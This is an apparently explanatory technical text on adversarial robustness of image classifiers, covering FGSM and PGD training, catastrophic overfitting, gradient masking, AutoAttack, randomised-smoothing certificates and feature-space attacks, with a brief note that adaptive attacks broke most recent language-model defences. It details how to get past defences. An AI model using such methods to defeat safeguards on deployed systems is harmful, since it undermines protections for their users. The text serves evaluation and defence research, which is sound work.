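Without adversarial training, the MNIST architecture scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, the drop was nearly eight points, from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the trained network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues called that result "still far from satisfactory", and later networks have improved on it considerably.

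Training probably worked so much better on MNIST partly because its pixels are mostly close to black or white. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, and a threshold between the two undoes the change. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network, they found that only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and that each of these rescaled the image and cut off values below a threshold. Colour photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so thresholding can't undo the attack in the same way.

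However, thresholding did not fully explain the robustness. When these features were built into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker's budget went a little past 0.3. The network also seemed to resist large l2 perturbations, but later attacks cast doubt on this.

### Attacks built on other networks

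The last two rows of the table are black-box results. Perturbations from a normally trained copy barely lowered the robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy, from 87.3% on clean images to 86.0%. Perturbations from another robust copy lowered it far more. A transfer test of a robust model is therefore too easy unless the attack is built on a model that is also robust.

Adversarial training also made attacks transfer less well between networks of the same kind. When two copies of a narrower CIFAR-10 network were trained normally, perturbations made on one reduced the other's accuracy to 6.6%. When both copies were trained against PGD attacks, accuracy was 57.7%.

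### Capacity

Even a good optimiser can't find a robust classifier if the network can't represent one. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the squares drawn around each point, and a boundary that avoids every square has to bend much more.

The first experiments used MNIST. They started with a tiny network (2 filters, then 4, then 64 hidden units) and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits when trained normally, but under PGD training they gave the same class for every image, which made them robust to perturbations but useless as classifiers. Larger networks did learn under PGD training, and their loss on adversarial examples kept falling as they grew.

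The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. After PGD training, the narrow network scored 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under 20-step PGD, while the wide one scored 87.3% and 45.8%. The extra width added almost eight points of clean accuracy but only about two of robust accuracy. Capacity seems necessary, but these results give no reason to think that width alone would have closed the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

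### The cost of each attack step

The forward and backward pass in each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Training with K steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as normal training, because each update needs K passes for the attack and one for the parameters (*Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training*, 2020). With the seven steps used on CIFAR-10, training takes about eight times as much computation.

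Timings in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) fit this rule closely. On one graphics card, an epoch (one pass over the data) took 105 seconds with 7-step PGD training and 25 seconds with single-step training. The rule predicts a ratio of 8 to 2, or 4, and the measured ratio is 4.1. The paper also timed "free" adversarial training, which uses a single backward pass to update both the perturbation and the parameters. This method took 13 seconds per epoch but needed many more epochs.

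Wong and colleagues got PGD training to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 17.5 minutes, and single-step training in just over 6 minutes. The original recipe took about 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speed-up came from a smaller network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. Replacing seven steps with one contributed the remaining factor of about three.

### Why single-step training failed, and how it came back

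Training on one-step FGSM examples takes a quarter of the computation of training on seven-step examples, but the 2017 experiments seemed to rule it out. The wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples failed completely against PGD. FGSM attacks even raised its accuracy, from 90.3% on clean images to 95.1%.

Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its perturbations vary so little that a network can learn to recognise them and use them as hints about the label. This didn't happen with small budgets, because FGSM finds nearly the same points as PGD in that case.

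Wong and colleagues brought the method back with a small change. They started δ at a random point in the cube, took one FGSM step of α = 10/255, and clipped the result to the usual 8/255. These are their CIFAR-10 results under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts:

| Training attack | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, α = 8/255 | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 44.01% | 12 min |
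| Random start, α = 10/255 | 46.06% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 0.00% | 12 min |
| 7-step PGD | 50.69% | 69 min |

"Fast Is Better Than Free" describes single-step training as being as effective as PGD training. Its single-step result does match the 45.8% accuracy under attack reported for PGD training in 2017, but the paper's own PGD run scored 4.6 points higher than its single-step run.

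The robustness was real, at least on MNIST. Integer programming gave the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, so a weak attack could not have inflated the results. The network trained against a single-step attack scored 96.8%, and the one trained against PGD scored 96.7%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which training goes well for a while and then accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero. Wong and colleagues could partly rescue such runs by checking PGD accuracy during training and stopping before the drop.

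Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. This measure equals 1 when the loss is linear throughout the ball, so the drop meant that the gradient FGSM used no longer indicated how the loss changed elsewhere in the ball.

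A random start prevented the problem only at smaller budgets. It kept training stable up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the final robust accuracy was 0%.

Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the cube, whereas plain FGSM uses only the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety wasn't what mattered. They proposed instead that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. Random-start perturbations with a step of 10/255 have about the same average Euclidean length as plain FGSM perturbations with a step of 7/255. Plain FGSM training with the 7/255 step and early stopping reached 45.35%, close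 to the 45.60% of the random-start version, which is consistent with their explanation.

The collapse doesn't require a deep network either. They reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find a particular filter that caused the collapse.

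The proposed fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss when gradient alignment is low. It prevented collapse even at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, but training took about three times as long as FGSM training, which cancels much of the time FGSM saves.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Dozens of repairs have followed, usually tested under different conditions. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented over twenty methods and trained them all on the same network for 100 epochs, three times each. They scored them with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. A selection of the CIFAR-10 results, with standard deviations across runs:

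| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 s |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |

FGSM avoids a score of zero here because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. LIET, which removes label information during training, scores within half a point of PGD training and takes little more than a third of the time. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points, so a good result from a single run is weak evidence in this field.

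In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in particular training images. They sorted each batch by the network's confidence in the correct class and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. This did little harm with confident examples, but tended to cause collapse with the least confident ones, most of which the network already got wrong. Their method therefore gives uncertain examples smaller budgets. When the network gets an example wrong, the method also changes the training label to put more weight on the correct class and less on the leading wrong one. It reached 59.33% against 50-step PGD, though PGD scores can be misleading here. In Pan and Yao's tests, LIET beats multi-step training under PGD but loses to it under AutoAttack.

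In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same group compares the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, in which the FGSM perturbation is the trigger that reveals the class. This is close to the old idea of label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network also loses almost all the features it shared between classes. These accounts are compatible, and some may describe consequences of the collapse rather than causes.

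Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's parameters every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the parameters, and the averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed about 70% or more of the robustness. Because the loss is so flat along that line, gradient descent barely pushes the parameters back. The training loss can stay low while robustness collapses because it is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

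The repair resets the parameters to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with a stronger single-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs on its own. With resets, none of four runs collapsed, and the average AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%. This matched PGD training in about half the time.

Pan calculates that the four runs are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, and only one of them triggered the reset. With a threshold of 8 points, that run finished with 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already degraded, and the run finished with 7.94%. Resets can't rescue plain FGSM training either, because there the average eventually drifts along with the parameters. In one collapsed run, PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high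 while robustness on the test set disappeared, so the reset would never have been triggered.

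## How can one tell whether an attack has found the worst case?

A failed attack proves little, because it may have missed a harmful perturbation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that establishing a defence means showing that no attack can succeed, even though a single successful attack is enough to break it.

### Gradient masking

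PGD follows the gradient, so extra steps don't help if the gradient carries no useful information. In gradient masking, a model's gradients mislead attacks and make the model look more robust than it is. The harmful perturbations still exist, and an attacker can find them by searching another way. The FGSM-trained network that resisted FGSM but not PGD is a mild case, because its gradients misled only the single-step attack.

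Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They found three causes and a way around each.

Some defences include a step with no usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Values of 0.37 and 0.38 both become 0.4, so the gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the defence forwards with the rounding included, but compute the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still good enough to guide the attack over many updates to the image.

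Other defences transform the image at random, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. Here the attacker averages the gradients from many draws.

The remaining cause is a very long computation, such as a loop that repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps, so over a hundred steps the gradient can become too small to use (slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003) or too large (slopes of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000). The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

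Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks reduced six of these to between 0% and 9% accuracy, within the budgets that the defences' own papers had set, and the seventh to 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the papers added. The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy, about what its paper had reported, and a related method kept 15% at half the budget.

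### The MNIST network under l2 attacks

Masking can also arise unintentionally. In an early version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, also had "quite good accuracy" against l2 perturbations as large as 4.5. They noted that perturbations of that size could confuse even a person. When a network seems to withstand changes that large, there is reason to suspect that the attack missed the worst case.

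Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the same network in many ways. These are some of their results for l2 attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy at a budget of 1.5 | Median perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96% | none found for most images |
| Iterative gradient attack | 88% | 4.8 |
| The same, with slopes estimated from outputs | 88% | 3.4 |
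| Pointwise Attack (no gradients) | 71% | 1.9 |
| Boundary Attack (no gradients) | 37% | 1.4 |
| Best l2 attack for each image | 35% | 1.4 |

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping only moves that leave it misclassified. It uses only the class the network picks.

The network's learned thresholding probably causes the masking. Suppose a filter outputs zero for any pixel value below 0.3. Raising a black pixel slightly then has no effect, so its slope is zero and a gradient attack leaves it unchanged. An l2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 could get nine black pixels past the threshold by raising each to 0.5, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5, but it can't use the gradient to choose which nine. Estimating the slopes numerically wouldn't help much, because the true slopes are zero.

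Mądry and colleagues have since corrected the paper to say that PGD overestimates the network's l2 robustness, possibly because the threshold filters mask the gradient, and have added results from a gradient-free attack. They still describe the network as more robust to l2 attacks than a normally trained one. Schott and colleagues' results support this, but the advantage is modest. Their normally trained network kept 8% accuracy at the same budget, with a median perturbation of 1.1. The adversarially trained network did worse against attacks that change as few pixels as possible, with a median of four pixels compared with nine for the normally trained network.

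The case also shows a limit of the "first-order adversary" conjecture, because the network was fragile even though it resisted first-order attacks as a class. Every gradient attack that Schott and colleagues tried under the l2 norm left at least 88% accuracy, roughly as the conjecture predicts for a network that withstands PGD.

Training on l2 attacks as well may not fix this. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network on gradient attacks under the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms together. The network learned to resist the l-infinity attacks but only appeared to resist the l2 and l1 attacks, and its accuracy fell to 52% under gradient-free attacks. Training against strong gradient attacks can therefore produce gradient masking, which testing with the same attacks won't reveal.

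### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in the same 2020 paper as Auto-PGD, so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune attacks by hand. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

| Part | How it searches | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Climbs the usual loss and adjusts its own step size | A badly chosen step size |
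| Auto-PGD on the DLR loss | Climbs a loss that compares the leading classes' scores | Gradients that vanish in overconfident networks, and high losses that cause no error |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary | Weaknesses of attacks that maximise a loss within a fixed budget |
| Square Attack | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using only the output scores | Gradient masking |

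DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", where logits are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. If z_y is the correct class's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, then

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is positive when the network is wrong and negative when it is right. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the prediction nor the DLR loss, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes zero, so ordinary PGD can't move.

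Using only one of these attacks can distort comparisons between defences as well as their scores. Liu and colleagues attacked several adversarially trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. A network trained with HAT, a later variant of adversarial training, outscored one trained with the original PGD method by 9.6 points under Auto-PGD alone, but by 5.5 points under AutoAttack.

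Their own attack, SDM, tries to widen the gap between the most probable wrong class and the correct class. It first lowers the correct class's probability, then suppresses the runners-up one at a time, in order of rank, so that their probability can collect in a single wrong class. Across eight defended networks, replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average success rate by 0.41 points. SDM alone had a success rate 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's but took 15–20% of the computation. On one large ImageNet model, AutoAttack took 112 hours on a single graphics card and SDM took about three, and their success rates differed by 0.21 points.

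A gain of 0.41 points suggests that AutoAttack was close to the best current attacks can do on ordinary adversarially trained networks. It doesn't show how far either attack is from the worst case, since both could miss the same perturbations.

AutoAttack is less reliable on other kinds of defence. Croce and colleagues restrict their RobustBench leaderboard to models that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time, and contain no optimisation loop, which excludes all three causes that Athalye and colleagues identified. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a model on which gradient attacks can fail even though its front end is fully differentiable. According to the same paper, gradient-free attacks such as Square can be weak against randomised ensembles, which choose among several networks at random. If such an ensemble also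 masks its gradients, all four parts of AutoAttack may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. For example, if the defence includes a rounding step, the attacker might pretend that the step isn't there. No single recipe works against every defence, so designing adaptive attacks is hard to automate.

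Schott and colleagues built such an attack against their own defence, which classifies a digit by finding which of ten generative models, one per digit, best reproduces it. The attack moves the image in small steps towards the best reproduction from a wrong digit's model. At an l2 budget of 1.5, the defence kept 85% accuracy against this attack, 83% against the general-purpose Boundary Attack, and 80% against the best attack for each image. A tailored attack isn't always the strongest, so evaluators should run standard attacks as well.

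Language-model defences have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attacks broke most of the recent defences tested, many of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius can change the prediction. The share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and the share it still classifies correctly under an attack is an upper bound. If the bounds are close, the attack has nearly found the worst case.

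Exact methods are too slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how large an l2 perturbation this smoothed classifier must withstand. If the network returns the top class on noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the certified radius is

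R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If p is 0.99, the radius rises to 1.16.

The proof considers the worst network consistent with p. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The cloud before the shift and the cloud after it overlap heavily, so the network's answers can't change much on average. The largest possible drop occurs when the decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, and then the top class's probability falls from p to

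Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example with p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 could lower the probability to 0.61 at worst. At length 0.64, the worst-case probability falls to one half, so the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than that.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be as fragile as before.

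Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates a lower confidence bound from random samples. This limits the radius even for a perfect classifier. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 1.60 when σ = 0.5. The corners of the usual l-infinity cube for CIFAR-10 are 1.74 from its centre, so no certificate with these settings can cover the whole cube.

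### Certifying a representation

Randomised smoothing in this form certifies a class label. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a representation. The method averages the encoder's representations of many noisy copies of an image, each scaled to length 1. The certificate bounds how far an attack on the input can turn this average away from the clean one. It does not cover an attacker who adds δ directly to the activations.

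The calculation starts from the average cosine similarity between the representations of the noisy copies and that of the clean image. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Let S be half of one plus that average, which puts it between 0 and 1. For any l2 perturbation of length at most ε, provided Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ, the similarity between the clean representation and the smoothed, attacked one is at least

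2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

This contains the same expression as ordinary smoothing, with S in place of p. If the average similarity is 0.8, then S is 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the guaranteed similarity is about 0.57. The guaranteed similarity stays above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.30.

Xia and colleagues tested three image encoders trained to match pictures with text. Ordinary encoders react strongly to noise, so they added a denoiser before each encoder and a small correcting network after it, and left the encoder itself unchanged. The table gives the results at σ = 0.5, where an image counts as certified if its guaranteed similarity is above 0.5:

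| Encoder | Average radius without additions | Average radius with additions | Images certified at ε = 0.5, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% |

For CLIP at a budget of 0.5, the certificates guarantee that at least 37.2% of images are protected. Neither PGD nor Auto-PGD pushed any image's similarity below 0.5, so the true share is somewhere between 37.2% and 100%. At a budget of 8, PGD left 79.8% of images protected and Auto-PGD left 5.4%, so anyone who had run only PGD would have badly overestimated the protection.

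The certificates also cover predictions based on cosine similarity. On 50 ImageNet classes, the average certified radius for CLIP was 0.82, compared with 0.83 for ordinary randomised smoothing. These radii are larger than those for the representation itself because a representation can move a long way without coming closer to a different class. At the same noise level, CLIP's average radius was only 0.035 for matching photographs to captions, where many captions are nearly as good as the right one.

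The classification results under attack warrant more caution. With CLIP, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 86.8% at a budget of 0.5 and 86.2% at a budget of 16. A 32-fold increase in the budget should lower accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points. The attacks targeted the representation rather than the class scores, so an attack aimed directly at a wrong class might lower accuracy much further.

### A list of checks

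Athalye and colleagues give five warning signs of masked gradients, and checks 2 to 5 below cover them. They caution that these signs may not reveal every case, so a model that passes the checks could still be fragile.

1. Add steps and restarts until the measured accuracy stops falling. If it is still falling, the attack hasn't finished.
2. Compare a single-step attack with an iterative one. The iterative attack should do at least as much damage. The MNIST network passes this check under the l2 norm, with 96% accuracy against one step and 88% against many.
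3. Run attacks that don't use the model's gradients, including perturbations transferred from another robust model. If they beat the white-box attack, the gradients are probably misleading it. The MNIST network fails this check, because the Boundary Attack reduces its accuracy to 37%.
4. Raise the budget. Accuracy should keep falling and eventually reach zero. With pixels between 0 and 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a model that still scores well above chance at that budget has a faulty evaluation.
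5. Try at least 100,000 random perturbations on images that survived the gradient attack. Random sampling shouldn't find errors that the gradient attack missed.
6. Attack with more than one loss, including one that compares the correct class with the strongest wrong class.
7. Attack the complete defence, including any preprocessing, and average the gradients if any part of it is random.
8. Score each image by whichever attack does best on it. Reporting the average accuracy of several attacks hides failures that an attacker could exploit.
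9. Where a certificate is available, report it beside the attack result, for the same model, norm and budget.

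## How does attacking a representation differ from attacking the input?

Researchers use "feature-space attack" for two kinds of attack. A representation attack adds a perturbation δ to the activations, so the attacker needs access to the running model's internals. A feature-guided input attack changes the input and uses the network's representation only to set the goal or measure distance. The result is still an image, so anyone who can submit images to the model can use it.

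### Copying another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and a guide image x′ from another class. They looked for a small change to the source that would give it the guide's representation:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x′)‖₂² over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The class label doesn't appear in this objective. They used a version of L-BFGS that keeps each pixel within its limits, but PGD can attack the same objective by stepping downhill on the distance:

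δ ← project(δ − α · sign(∇_δ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x′)‖₂²)).

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) takes repeated gradient steps to reduce the distance between f(x + δ) and a target vector. The target can be any vector, including one that no real image produced. An attacker without a target can instead push f(x + δ) as far as possible from f(x), but must start from a random δ because the squared distance between them has zero gradient at δ = 0.

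Sabour and colleagues attacked 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, with a budget of 10/255. They altered the source image in each pair to match the guide image's features at FC7, a late layer with 4,096 units. The network never gave an altered image its source's class, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's class. In a separate measurement at the same layer and budget, the altered image's features were, on average, 12% as far from the guide's as the source's were. At an early convolutional layer, the figure was 66%.

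The altered images' representations also lay among those of natural images. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours at FC7. The representations of images perturbed only to produce a wrong label, as in the original 2013 attack, did not lie among those of natural images in this way.

The attack depends on the network's curvature. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, the best perturbations left at least 80% of the distance. Training matters less. The attack again left 12% of the distance at FC7 when random orthonormal weights replaced the trained ones, so the architecture alone can make late features this easy to move. The method was less reliable on handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, where it sometimes needed perturbations so large that traces of the guide became visible.

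### Measuring the budget in features

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used the representation as the limit instead of the goal. Their attacker wants a wrong label, as usual, but may change the pixels by any amount as long as the features stay close:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here φ(x) combines activations from several layers of an image network into one vector. It first scales the activations at each position in the image to length 1 across channels, then divides each layer's activations by the square root of that layer's number of positions. The resulting distance between two images is a version of LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), an established measure of how different two pictures look.

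A limit on feature distance excludes Sabour and colleagues' images, even though a person would not notice the change. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure by showing participants about 2,800 pairs, each a photograph and an attacked copy. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average distance measured with AlexNet, another early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. The measure therefore ranks common attacks well, but it may still be wrong about some images an attacker could construct.

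PGD becomes harder under this limit because the allowed region is no longer a simple ball of pixels. Write J for the table of slopes of φ with respect to the input. A short step δ moves the features by about Jδ, so the best step of feature length η solves

maximise δ · ∇ₓL subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η,

and the solution points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇ₓL. This direction favours pixel changes that raise the loss while barely moving the features. The matrix is far too large to invert, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step with five rounds of an iterative solver. They approximate the projection too. By their count, each step takes about a dozen forward passes and nearly as many backward passes, where ordinary PGD needs one of each.

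The stronger attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), avoids most of this. It subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the feature distance exceeds ε, and follows the gradient of the result. A faster version omits the final projection, so it sometimes exceeds the budget. That makes it unsuitable for testing, but it is fast enough for adversarial training.

The table gives the accuracies of ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. The attack budgets are 8/255 for l-infinity and 1 for l2. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack changes colours across the whole image. "All four" counts only the images that a network classifies correctly under each of the four attacks listed before it.

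| Training attack | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Whichever of the four is worst | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, network's own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
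| Perceptual, AlexNet's features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training used none of the four attacks, but it did at least as well against their combination as training on all four did, and took about a quarter of the time. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy against a combination of five attacks, while the best training on a single attack reached 12.3%. However, the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks were about 19 or 20 points less accurate against l-infinity attacks than the network trained on those attacks, and the version with AlexNet's features also lost 15 points of clean accuracy. None of the networks withstood LPA well.

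### Changing an image's style

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, searched over activations but still delivered an image. An encoder E, made of the early layers of a standard image network, computes features. The attack changes these features, and a trained decoder D turns them back into a picture for the target model M. The attacker chooses the feature change a to

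maximise L(M(D(a(E(x)))), y).

For each channel of the encoder's output, the attacker can rescale only the mean and standard deviation across the image, and must keep the pattern of high and low values. Work on style transfer, such as redrawing a photograph in the manner of a painting, treats these two statistics as a picture's style. In the untargeted attack, each can grow or shrink by a factor of at most 1.5, so a channel with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 can end up with a mean between 1.33 and 3 and a standard deviation between 0.67 and 1.5.

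Xu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. Its accuracy was 77.84% on clean images, 41.43% under PGD, and 7.05% under the style attack. Accuracy was still 77.35% when images passed through the decoder with no feature change, so the decoder itself did not cause the drop. When participants had to pick the more realistic image from a pair, they chose the attacked image over the original 41.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could see no difference.

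The style attack's images differ from the originals by far more than the pixel budget, so the network had never trained on anything like them. The drop from 41% to 7% therefore doesn't mean that the style attack searches better than PGD. In a preliminary experiment, training on style attacks reduced their success rate by 27% but didn't protect against PGD, and PGD training didn't protect against style attacks.

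### Adding the perturbation to the activations

A representation attack solves

maximise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where the norm now measures a change in activations. The attacker computes h = f(x) once and then repeats the l2 step

δ ← project(δ + α · ∇ₕL/‖∇ₕL‖₂),

taking the gradient at h + δ. For an l-infinity budget, the sign of the gradient replaces the normalised gradient, as it does for pixels. There is no counterpart to the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, unless the attacker adds one.

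Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, define both input and representation attacks, mainly to ask which of them transfer between models. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give two training objectives that differ only in whether the perturbation δ is applied to the input or to the activations. They perturb activations during training to prepare a model for failures that nobody has yet found, and they don't expect a real attacker to have access to the activations.

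The perceptual attack's step has a close relation to this one. Suppose the feature distance is plain l2 distance at the layer where g begins. Since ∇ₓL = Jᵀ∇ₕL, a perceptual step moves the activations along

J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇ₕL.

The matrix in front of ∇ₕL removes every component that a small change to the input could not produce, so the perceptual attack takes the same step as the representation attack, but without those components.

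### When one kind of robustness guarantees the other

Suppose that f never stretches distances by more than a factor of K, so that

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖.

Suppose f maps the input x to the activations, g maps the activations to the output, and K is a Lipschitz constant of f. An input perturbation of size at most ε moves the activations by at most Kε. If g gives the right answer for every change to f(x) of size up to Kε, no input perturbation within ε can cause an error. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) uses the same inequality in reverse to show that an attacker must change the input by at least r/K to move the representation by r.

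In terms of the loss, the worst case over the latent ball is at least as bad as the worst case over the input ball:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x + δ)), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ Kε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

Surviving a latent PGD attack of size Kε doesn't establish the guarantee, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the right-hand side.

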